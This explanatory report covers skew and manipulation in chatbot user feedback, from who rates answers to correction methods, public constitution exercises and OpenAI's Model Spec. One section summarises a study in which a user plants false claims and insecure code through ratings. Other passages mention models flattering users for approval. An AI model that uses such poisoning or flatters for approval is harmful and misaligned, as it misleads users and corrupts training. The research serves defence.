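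Chatbot companies don't publish each user's ratings, but X publishes them for Community Notes, a system in which volunteers rate explanatory notes attached to posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million of these ratings and found that 20% of raters supplied roughly 80% of them. The busiest raters were also more politically polarised. X's algorithm shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Even so, in simulations, leaving out a small fraction of the busiest raters substantially changed which notes appeared.

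Chatbot ratings may well be as concentrated as those on Community Notes, but the finding about polarisation is harder to apply to chatbots. Community Notes volunteers sign up to judge other people's posts and keep returning to the same authors, whereas chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

Frequent raters can also be more representative than occasional ones. The research on reviews found that people who review many products, and choose them less selectively, better reflect what customers in general think. Someone who rates every answer out of habit rates the dull ones as well as the infuriating ones. A company's heaviest raters may therefore be more representative if they rate routinely than if they rate only when something provokes them.

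### The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users

Direct evidence about who gives feedback to chatbots is scarce. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey is more than three years old and reached an unusual group. They advertised it on their own social media accounts, on forums for developers and ChatGPT users, and on a Discord server for ChatGPT enthusiasts. They also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. There they accepted only fluent English speakers and asked screening questions about using chatbots and giving feedback.

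Of the 526 participants, more than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. Over half lived in Europe outside the UK. Before ChatGPT, 41% had used AI, machine learning or data science tools more than casually, and 21% worked or had worked in a related field.

These figures describe who answered the survey, so they don't show that young men rate more often than other users. The types of feedback people gave were broadly similar across demographic groups. Habits and experience were better predictors. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both links were weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People with training in AI also seemed more likely to have written comments, but that link fell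 just short of statistical significance.

Eighty percent of respondents reported giving no feedback outside ChatGPT, so they could reach OpenAI only through its own buttons and forms, or through how they behaved in conversations. Of the 78 people who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third hadn't known the features existed. Among those who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, well behind contributing to AI development or reporting a bug.

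Cooper and Zafiroglu stress that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users, or even the users who give feedback. Because respondents were screened, the share who had given feedback in ChatGPT (84%) doesn't show how common that is among users. The answers also depend on memory, as when 53% of the respondents who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

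The rate appears to be much lower in company logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, they rated about 0.6% of turns, and only about 2% of conversations contained any rating. Using a coding assistant at work is different from using ChatGPT at home, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the survey attracted unusually keen raters or that people remembered rating more often than they did.

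ChatGPT's users have also changed since 2023, when surveys found that about 15% of American adults had tried it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and the early gap between men and women had narrowed dramatically. The excess of men in the 2023 survey is therefore a poor guide to who uses ChatGPT now.

Newer research can use records instead of relying on users' memory. ChatGPT users can export their data, which can include a list of the answers they have rated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) paid 300 users, recruited through Prolific, to share such files along with their conversations. These lists could show how unevenly ratings are spread across users, although people willing to share their chat history for a few dollars may not be typical either.

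The make-up of the raters matters only if groups judge answers differently. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator should treat both comments alike. Answers differed with age, politics and education, but differed little between men and women. People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than graduates of accepting different treatment. On a question like this, too many graduates among the raters would distort the result more than too many men. Models trained on different groups' answers also behaved differently, so an unbalanced group of raters can affect how a trained system behaves.

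### Who is over-represented in each channel

| Channel | Group probably over-represented | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs in ChatGPT | Daily users | Measured, in the 2023 survey |
| Comments in ChatGPT | People with earlier experience of AI tools | Measured, in the 2023 survey |
| Hearts in Meta AI | People in emotional conversations | Measured, by Meta |
| Implicit signals | Heavy users | Inferred, because more messages produce more signals |
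| Public issue trackers | Programmers | Inferred, from what the trackers are for |
| Reddit | Young, white, educated men | Measured for Reddit, inferred for its ChatGPT forum |
| X | English speakers | Inferred |
| Direct contact with the company | Paying and enterprise customers | Inferred |

Emotionally engaged users may have a large influence even though they are few. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to check about 6,000 heavy users for signs of emotional engagement, such as pet names. Most users almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. If emotional chats attract extra ratings in ChatGPT as they attract hearts in Meta AI, a small group supplies much of the reward for warmth. This is an inference, because the two findings come from different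 products.

Emotional uses also stand out on Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 137,154 posts from the site's main ChatGPT forum, found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to increase almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's own figures put companionship and social or emotional issues at only 1.9% of messages. A few heavy posters can't have dominated the forum, because the posts came from 89,346 people, or about 1.5 posts each. The GPT-4o protest posts that Lai studied were much more concentrated, coming from only 381 accounts.

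Dai and colleagues point out that people post about what they think is worth posting. A forum is therefore a bad measure of how people use a product, but it can give early warning of a problem that affects a minority. The monitoring method they propose would have detected the rise in emotional posts by October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. However, they tested it in hindsight, and a company watching dozens of trends at the time might not have known which one to worry about.

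Programmers can report faults in several coding tools through public issue trackers, where anyone can describe a problem in detail and follow what happens to the report. Most users, such as someone who gets poor advice about a tenancy agreement, have no similar channel. Yet programming accounts for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

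A few people can file a large share of the reports on issue trackers. Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected 600 reports from public trackers and forums about problems affecting blind, low-vision or colour-blind developers. Five people filed 44.3% of the reports about GitHub Copilot. For each of the other four tools, the five people who filed the most accounted for between 7.2% and 14%.

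The few people who reported problems with Copilot may have helped other developers. Project maintainers joined the discussion on 66.4% of the Copilot reports, compared with 4.2% for Claude Code and 2.8% for OpenAI's Codex. Automated accounts closed 73.8% of the Claude Code reports. Haque suggests that the Copilot reporters may have been doing sustained accessibility testing, though their roles are unknown. If so, five persistent people could represent thousands of blind developers better than a random sample of Copilot users, very few of whom would be blind. It is unclear from the data whether the maintainers responded because these people persisted, or whether Microsoft would have given the reports the same attention anyway.

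There is less evidence about X. The campaign to save GPT-4o produced posts in 38 languages, so English speakers are not the only people who protest there. Their advantage is probably that the staff and journalists who can act on the posts mostly work in English. Researchers also favor English. Lai examined only English posts, Haque discarded reports in other languages, and Frik and colleagues left out products that weren't available in English.

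Enterprise customers can threaten to cancel a large contract, and many presumably have a contact at the AI company. Their complaints probably get more attention than a free user's, but companies don't publish figures that would confirm this. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which shows that it was willing to meet their wishes but doesn't show whether they had complained the most.

### Leaving instead of complaining

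A dissatisfied customer can complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that loyalty to a product makes people more likely to stay and complain. He also warned that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave if they can find something better, and the firm then loses the critics it most needs. Competition should therefore affect how many complaints a firm receives. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, cites a study of tweets to U.S. airlines that found more complaints in markets with fewer competitors.

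The GPT-4o protest fits this theory well. People who thought of the model as a friend couldn't replace it with one from Google or Anthropic, so they had a strong reason to protest. Someone who used ChatGPT to tidy up emails could easily switch to a rival and never tell OpenAI why. If many people did so, OpenAI would have heard disproportionately from people attached to the old model.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each developer's follow-up messages, and its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. Developers who stopped using the assistant in the second month had tended to write more negative messages in the first, but the correlation was only 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. About 7% of all turns expressed something negative, over ten times the share that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People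 who leave without rating a response may therefore still have complained to the model itself.

In the same data, conversations with a negative mood averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, probably because the developers kept trying to get a usable answer. A company that treated continuing a conversation as a sign of approval, as Meta did with its AI characters, would count some of its most frustrated users as highly satisfied.

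Hirschman's theory fits less well when people don't notice that quality has fallen, because it assumes that customers see the decline and then choose between leaving and complaining. A person whose chatbot has begun to flatter them may think it has improved, and so do neither. Hirschman also assumes that exit warns a firm through lost revenue. When a free user leaves a chatbot, the company loses no subscription revenue, and its retention figures show that the user left but not why.

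### Complaints about cold buildings, fallen trees and fraud

A city that gets no complaints about a building's heating can't tell whether the heating works or the tenants haven't complained. AI companies have the same problem, and researchers who study cities have found several ways to work around it.

Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (*Equity in 311 Reporting*, 2017) used the age, value, boiler type and other features of New York apartment buildings to predict which ones would break the city's heating rules. They checked which buildings had complaints to 311, the city's helpline. In 19,317 buildings, or 13.8% of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. Neighbourhoods with many such buildings had lower incomes, more residents from minority groups and more people with limited English than neighbourhoods where people complained more than expected.

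The predictions were rough, however. The city had recorded heating violations in only about 5% of buildings over the previous three winters, so many of the buildings where no one complained were probably warm. But the official count may have been too low because some violations went unreported.

Duplicate reports offer a way to do without such predictions. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, reasoned that the first report about a fallen tree proves that the problem exists, and that the pace of later reports reveals how readily people nearby report things:

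reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ time the problem stayed open after the first report

In New York and Chicago, some neighbourhoods reported problems about three times as quickly as others, even for similar incidents. In New York, the faster neighbourhoods tended to be richer, whiter and more densely populated, with more graduates. To illustrate a threefold gap, suppose a fallen tree, once reported, attracts three more reports in 30 days in one neighbourhood and one more in another. The reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.033 a day, so the average wait for a first report would be 10 days in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second.

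Raval had the companies' own customer lists for nine American fraud cases, which are better than an estimate, so he could compare the victims with the people who complained. In the largest case, about 12 million victims lost between $40 and $90 each and filed 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. In a case where the average loss was about $2,800, the rate was 144 per 1,000, so even then only about one in seven victims complained.

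Raval found that, after controlling for other characteristics, an entirely Black area had 61% fewer complaints per victim than an area with no Black residents. The equivalent figure for entirely Hispanic areas was 43%. The gap appeared whether losses were large or small, so he doubts that the cause was people not knowing where to complain and thinks lower social trust is more likely.

Black consumers complained less than others for each fraud they suffered. Complaint totals would have hidden this. In a larger set of complaints, Raval found higher rates per person in more heavily Black communities, which on its own might suggest that Black consumers are especially willing to complain.

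We can't infer from these studies which groups of chatbot users stay silent, because people's reasons for not phoning the city or a federal agency may not apply to clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The studies do show that some people can be several times as likely as others to report the same problem, and that we can't detect this difference from the number of complaints alone.

Unreported problems may matter more with chatbots than with city services. One neighbour can report a fallen tree for the whole street, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. An AI company does have an advantage over the city, though. If it keeps its conversation logs and privacy rules allow, it can search them for people who got a bad answer and never complained, much as Raval did with lists of fraud victims.

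### The people companies rarely hear from

Some people don't complain because they don't know anything went wrong, like the Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and still gave above-average ratings. In the formula at the start of this section, these users count as satisfied. Statistical correction can adjust for how readily different groups rate, but it can't recover complaints about problems that users never noticed.

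Speakers of languages that chatbots handle badly probably have more to complain about and fewer ways to complain. The evidence is indirect. Most respondents in the 2023 survey reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. Those who did report barriers most often named language and internet connections, even though most respondents had qualified for the survey by being fluent in English. In New York, the neighbourhoods that complained less had more residents with limited English. Raval's results point the other way, because the complaint gap for Hispanic areas was smaller where more residents had been born abroad or spoke another language.

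ChatGPT has been growing faster in lower-income countries, so the number of people affected is probably rising. Studies of these users also have gaps. A second paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected donated chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but two thirds of the donors were men, and the data doesn't include people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp or a search engine.

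The design of a product can also keep people from giving feedback. Frik and colleagues found products that accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. Some of the developers in Haque's study couldn't use buttons that appear only when a mouse pointer passes over them, because their voice-control software couldn't find the buttons. If a feedback button works this way, the people it excludes can't use it to report the problem. Others choose a different tool. One blind developer preferred Cursor's AI but used Copilot because it worked with a screen reader, a reason that Cursor's usage figures would not show.

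Children are missing from most of the research and from some feedback channels. The youngest age group in the 2023 survey began at 18, and the eBay users who tested feedback forms for Frik and colleagues were between 36 and 70. Parents, attorneys general and campaign groups speak for children, mostly about safety. A 15-year-old might agree with them and also want more privacy from their parents, or fewer refusals when they ask about sex education. There is little sign in the studies and lawsuits that anyone has asked teenagers what they want, though companies may survey them without publishing the results.

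Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT accepts feedback only from someone who has first given it a prompt. People affected by somebody else's conversation therefore can't rate it. Getting ratings from more users, or from a more representative group of them, wouldn't close this gap.

Some organisations keep their employees' reactions out of training, through exemptions like GitHub's for business customers. This protects confidential work, but AI developers may then learn what tone and how much caution people want mainly from those using AI on their own accounts, whose wishes may differ from those of a nurse or a paralegal at work. Large customers can still complain directly, but the complaint is more likely to come from a manager or someone in the IT department than from the employee who read the answer.

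## Can feedback be gamed, and can its skew be corrected?

Most users rarely rate anything, so a small group that rates on purpose can have a large influence. Suppose people send a chatbot one million messages and give hearts to 1,000 of the answers, which is about the rate Meta found. A group then sends 200 more messages and gives every answer a heart. The group sent 0.02% of the messages but gave a sixth of the hearts (200 of 1,200).

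If ordinary users rate a share *r* of *N* answers and the group adds *k* ratings:

group's share of ratings = *k* ÷ (*k* + *rN*)

A bigger company is harder to influence overall. With 100 million messages and 100,000 ordinary hearts, the group would need to add 20,000 hearts to supply a sixth of the total. But a campaign about one subject competes only with other ratings on that subject. If 100 of the ordinary hearts were for answers about a particular medicine, the group would need to add only 20 to supply a sixth of the hearts for those answers.

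Coordinated feedback can be legitimate. People with a rare illness might agree to give a thumbs-down to every answer that gets their condition wrong, and the company would benefit from listening to them. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's feedback features discourage this kind of collective input. A company that receives only separate clicks can't easily tell a patients' group from a group promoting a quack remedy.

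### Defences against coordinated ratings

A company can limit how many ratings it counts from each account. With a limit of five, the group would need 40 accounts for all 200 of its hearts to count. Getting them would be fairly easy if accounts are free, and harder if each one requires a phone number or a subscription. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people who rate often.

Filtering can remove suspicious ratings, such as those attached to nearly identical conversations or sent by many new accounts at once. A strict filter would also discard the patients' thumbs-down ratings, because they would look coordinated too.

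Competing rewards help when they measure what a feedback campaign would damage. Meta trained on users' heart reactions alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, so those other rewards would have worked against a campaign for dangerous answers. They might have done less against a campaign for a false but harmless-sounding claim, and Meta's heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

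### Planting content through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant content in a model this way. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. The attacker got the model to give a false or harmful answer some of the time and rated those answers highly. The researchers then trained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary feedback.

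With 200 planted examples in a training set of 2,000, the model often chose the planted content. Given two statements about an invented animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. With fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

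The number of planted examples mattered more than their share. In the financial news test, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a success rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the planted examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. If this also holds for commercial models, a company can't protect itself just by collecting more ordinary ratings.

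The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At first the invented animal and the fake news had no effect on these answers. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples were planted, 16% of answers contained the planted content. The exception was code, where the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions after only 200 planted examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

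They didn't test values, but their explanation suggests values could be vulnerable. A model can already both flatter and criticise, so a campaign for more flattery would only need to change which it tends to do.

The attack may not work on ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers trained two small open models directly on the ratings, without the competing rewards that Meta and OpenAI use, and they could not test companies' private safeguards. The results also depended heavily on the training method. When the researchers used a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the planted content appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers, although the paper calls these effects comparable.

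No real campaign is publicly known to have shifted a commercial model through ratings. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see the ratings, and a successful campaign might look like a change in taste. But campaigners have had less need to manipulate ratings, because they could appeal publicly to the people in charge. Users who wanted GPT-4o back, and those who complained to Musk about Grok, got changes this way within days or weeks.

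### Estimating what silent users thought

Ratings suffer from selection bias even when nobody is cheating. Morandi and Viswanathan propose a statistical correction that estimates the share of all answers that satisfied users, including answers nobody rated. Their method sorts conversations into topics, estimates the quality of the answers in each, and averages the topics according to how common they are among all conversations. This keeps a topic from counting for more just because it attracts many ratings. The model is "hierarchical" because it uses information from other topics to improve its estimates for topics with few ratings. It is "Bayesian" because it combines the data with prior assumptions and gives a range of plausible results.

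Ratings alone can't show how good the answers on a topic are, because the ratings also depend on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside information about how people rate. They assume that satisfied users rate around 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to rate, and they let both figures vary between topics. If half of a topic's ratings were positive and the ratio were exactly 2.5, its answers would have satisfied users 71% of the time.

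A test of the method with simulated feedback started from 20,000 answers in a public dataset and counted an answer as satisfying if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. About half the answers fitted no clear topic and were dropped, and simulated users rated the rest. The true share of satisfying answers was 62%. The estimate from the raw ratings was 26%, and the corrected estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Four other Bayesian models, which did not use the outside information, were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

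The table shows how the errors changed with the skew. The first column gives the upper limit on how much more often dissatisfied users could leave ratings than satisfied users within a topic.

| Maximum skew | Error of raw ratings (points) | Error after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

When there was no skew, the correction made the estimate worse, because it assumed that dissatisfied users rate more. Morandi and Viswanathan didn't test the opposite skew, in which satisfied users rate more readily. The simulation also suited the method, since satisfied users in the simulation rated 7% of the time on average, the same figure the method assumes.

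A company would have to choose its own figures, and the suggested method comes close to assuming the result. Morandi and Viswanathan advise starting from the assumption that about half of all answers are satisfying. If 34% of a product's ratings are positive, this implies that dissatisfied users are 66 ÷ 34, or about 1.9, times as likely to rate as satisfied users. Correcting the ratings by that ratio returns the assumed quality of 50%.

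They argue that the method isn't circular, because its assumptions are loose enough to work for any product with a true quality between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for commercial products. But the deployed system they cite has an estimated quality of 83%, which is outside that range. The method could still be useful to a company that regularly has people check a random sample of answers, because the company could then measure the skew instead of guessing it.

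The correction also assumes that feedback is honest. It would treat the 200 coordinated hearts like any others, a problem Morandi and Viswanathan leave to future work.

Reweighting can't recover the views of people who never respond. If a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of raters, a company can give each of its ratings a weight of four, provided that those who rate resemble those who don't. If nobody in the group rates, there are no ratings to reweight. If the other 80% of users are satisfied 90% of the time, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and more ratings from the same people would not narrow that range.

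Even a perfect sample would miss faults that users can't see, like the failed work for which Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the model.

### Asking people at random

A company can ask users to rate randomly chosen answers instead of waiting for them to volunteer ratings. If it asked about 1,000 answers, everyone replied, and 90% were satisfied, its estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the true satisfaction rate. Random requests would also make coordinated rating harder. If the company asked about one answer in 1,000, a group would have to send roughly 200,000 messages to submit 200 ratings.

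Many people would not reply to random requests for feedback, though, and some of the old skew would return if those who did were unusually happy or angry. These requests also reach only users, who would judge an answer right away, while flattery is still pleasant.

Organisers of panels and public deliberations can include people who don't use the product, and can ask them about rules as well as individual answers. Organisers also choose who takes part, so a campaign can't simply flood the vote. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this with about 1,000 people.

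### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that participants used Polis, an online platform for finding points of agreement in large groups, where they voted on statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

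The organisers wanted a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. But they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because others were confused in trial runs and submitted off-topic statements. The exercise therefore left out many Americans who knew little about chatbots but might still be affected by them.

Polis identified two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept the statements that had enough support in both. This rule favours common ground and leaves disagreements unsettled. For example, Anthropic left out both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

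The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts and values with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the models did equally well on language and math tests. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with one of the largest improvements on disability.

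Staff made many choices, including merging similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. Merging also protects against flooding, but it discards some information about how many people cared. Staff also had to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in training. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful responses, until Anthropic reduced the weight on harmlessness. The public, which had written the principles for one of these models, had no say over that weight.

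These were research models, not products. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) presented the method to other researchers and argued that developers should not be the only ones who decide how models behave.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked about 1,000 people to judge answers instead of writing rules. Participants lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.

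OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of roughly half, which measured the overlap between two lists of principles. The 80% figure may also overstate support for the Model Spec's text, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

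Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI agreed to clarify that its models may write political content for a broad audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults and political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI rejected the tailored content because it risked mass political targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica. It never showed participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

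In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from the same study. It contains around 15,000 criteria, spread across 986 prompts, for what a good answer should do or avoid. Participants rated the importance of these criteria and wrote some of them. Unlike a heart, a criterion gives a reason that other people can read and dispute.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two answers scored differently under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking better, agreeing on about three quarters of the comparisons, so an average can describe a group fairly well but still often fail to predict what one person wants.

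Averaging can also remove a minority's view. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria limited the answer to economic advantages, with no moral commentary, while others required it to discuss harm to women. OpenAI's shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, requires the answer to mention gender equality and drops the limit to economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the group's dominant views. They released the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and did not say that OpenAI would train its products on it.

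### Better feedback tools

Panels are occasional, so companies will still depend on ordinary feedback between them. In October 2026, Frik and colleagues proposed ways to make feedback tools easier to use. They had 24 experts at eBay, including designers, engineers and lawyers, judge the feedback tools of popular AI products against 11 standards. Common faults included buttons that were hard to find, unclear terms, and little attention to what users gain from giving feedback.

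Frik and colleagues then designed a prototype to make feedback quick and flexible for users and more informative for the company. If such a tool got more people to respond, it would reduce the influence of small groups. In the example of the million messages, raising the share of answers with a heart from 0.1% to 1% would cut the group's share of hearts from a sixth to about 2%. But the prototype was tested with 13 eBay users. Such a test can reveal confusing wording, but it can't show whether a different mix of people would respond. A better form could increase the skew if the extra reports came mainly from people who already complain.

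### Who decides what to do with the answers

Better sampling gives a company more accurate information, but the company still decides what to do with it. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that even public deliberation about a model's rules would not fundamentally change the balance of power between companies, users and the public. They want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with different groups about what AI models are for. A panel that ranks a chatbot's replies to lonely teenagers, for example, has no chance to discuss whether a company should offer teenagers a companion.

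Both exercises support this objection. OpenAI chose the prompts, reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept, and it says that proposals about rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed. Anthropic gave participants more control over the agenda by letting them write statements, but the organisers removed some of them, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

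OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its decision on political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored message can look harmless even if millions of them could distort an election. A binding vote on those rankings might have left out people who were not in the conversation, as thumbs ratings do. This is a good reason not to treat rankings as final, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should decide alone, since a regulator or an independent panel could weigh the same risks. OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did, but they can't make it act on the difference.

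## What do written specifications control, and do complaints rewrite them?

A proposal from a public panel changes ChatGPT only if OpenAI writes it into the Model Spec and then trains its models to follow the new wording. Other complaints can change a model while the Spec stays the same, and OpenAI often revises the Spec when nobody outside the company has complained. Readers can use the Spec's dated versions and release notes to tell some of these cases apart.

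### The Model Spec before and after October 2026

The Model Spec ranks instructions so that a model can choose between them when they conflict. The 27 October 2025 version gives each rule one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, including OpenAI through a system prompt |
| System | OpenAI, for example for one product or age group |
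| Developer | Companies that build on OpenAI's models |
| User | Users and developers, with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even through hints such as earlier chats |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping to build biological weapons. Most of the other rules are defaults. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

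One of OpenAI's "red-line" commitments is that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level. Truthfulness is above that level, so turning up the warmth setting should make a model gentler when discussing a harmful plan, but no less truthful.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

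- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. This section now contains the ranking of instructions.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety limits and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- Human agency is about leaving people better able to make their own decisions and carry them out.
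- Care covers consideration for everyone affected, respect for social and professional norms, and dependable work.

The rewrite changed less than the new headings suggest. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The red lines are the same, and the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged.

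In a new passage that bears directly on user ratings, OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. OpenAI therefore asks its models to consider what people would think on reflection, which a thumbs-up given a few seconds after the answer can't measure.

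### How the text enters training

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the October rewrite may have widened this contrast. The constitution still gives some direct guidance, such as that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions.

Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training examples and to rank answers, and OpenAI considers the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals. A company can also teach the model the text itself. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment technique, a model learns written safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers.

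OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps, but that no single method can teach everything in the Model Spec. It gives several reasons why its models fall short. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Training may also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, as it did with flattery in April 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI was exploring new training methods for the five values but had not published results.

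A match between the Spec and a model's behaviour doesn't show that the Spec came first. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour that is zero to three months ahead of its current models. It also says that much of the writing is "translation", in which staff simplify existing work on behaviour, safety and policy and make it more consistent. In such cases the Spec publicises decisions made elsewhere.

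### How closely models comply

In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% to 89%, depending on the model. In one test, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes one, because developers' instructions take priority over users'.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so it failed nearly 80 of the 596 conversations. Guo and Wolfe wrote simple, everyday scenarios and left out trick questions, so users trying to fool the model can't explain most of these failures. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least ten percentage points in almost every main section of the Spec, and by almost 30 in the section on doing good work. With 596 conversations, chance alone could move a score by almost three points in either direction, so the two-point gap between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking may be due to chance.

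Knowing which way the models fail would help answer whether feedback outweighs the Spec. If they err about equally towards flattery and harshness, the training is merely imprecise. If most failures are in the direction users like, something in training is probably rewarding approval. The overall compliance scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether models follow their specifications. Chan, who works at the research organisation GovAI, observes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is often unclear whether a rule is tested at all. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers whether the model avoids actions that destroy data, but has no clear test of whether it pauses for approval when it should. Tests can also miss what happens in very long conversations. Chan wants companies to report results for every behaviour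 in their specifications, before and after release, and to keep a list of serious violations.

Chan warns that such reporting could weaken the rules, since a company under pressure to show good results might make them vaguer or drop the ones that are hard for its models to follow.

### Where the text runs out

The Model Spec clearly resolves some conflicts. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. If honesty conflicts with warmth, the model should be polite but not tell white lies that would amount to flattery and harm the user's interests.

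The Spec still allows many different answers to the same request. Suppose someone shares a dull poem and asks for an opinion. An honest model could start with the one good line or with the clichés, and mention one weakness or six. All of these might comply with the Spec, so something else in training has to favour one of them.

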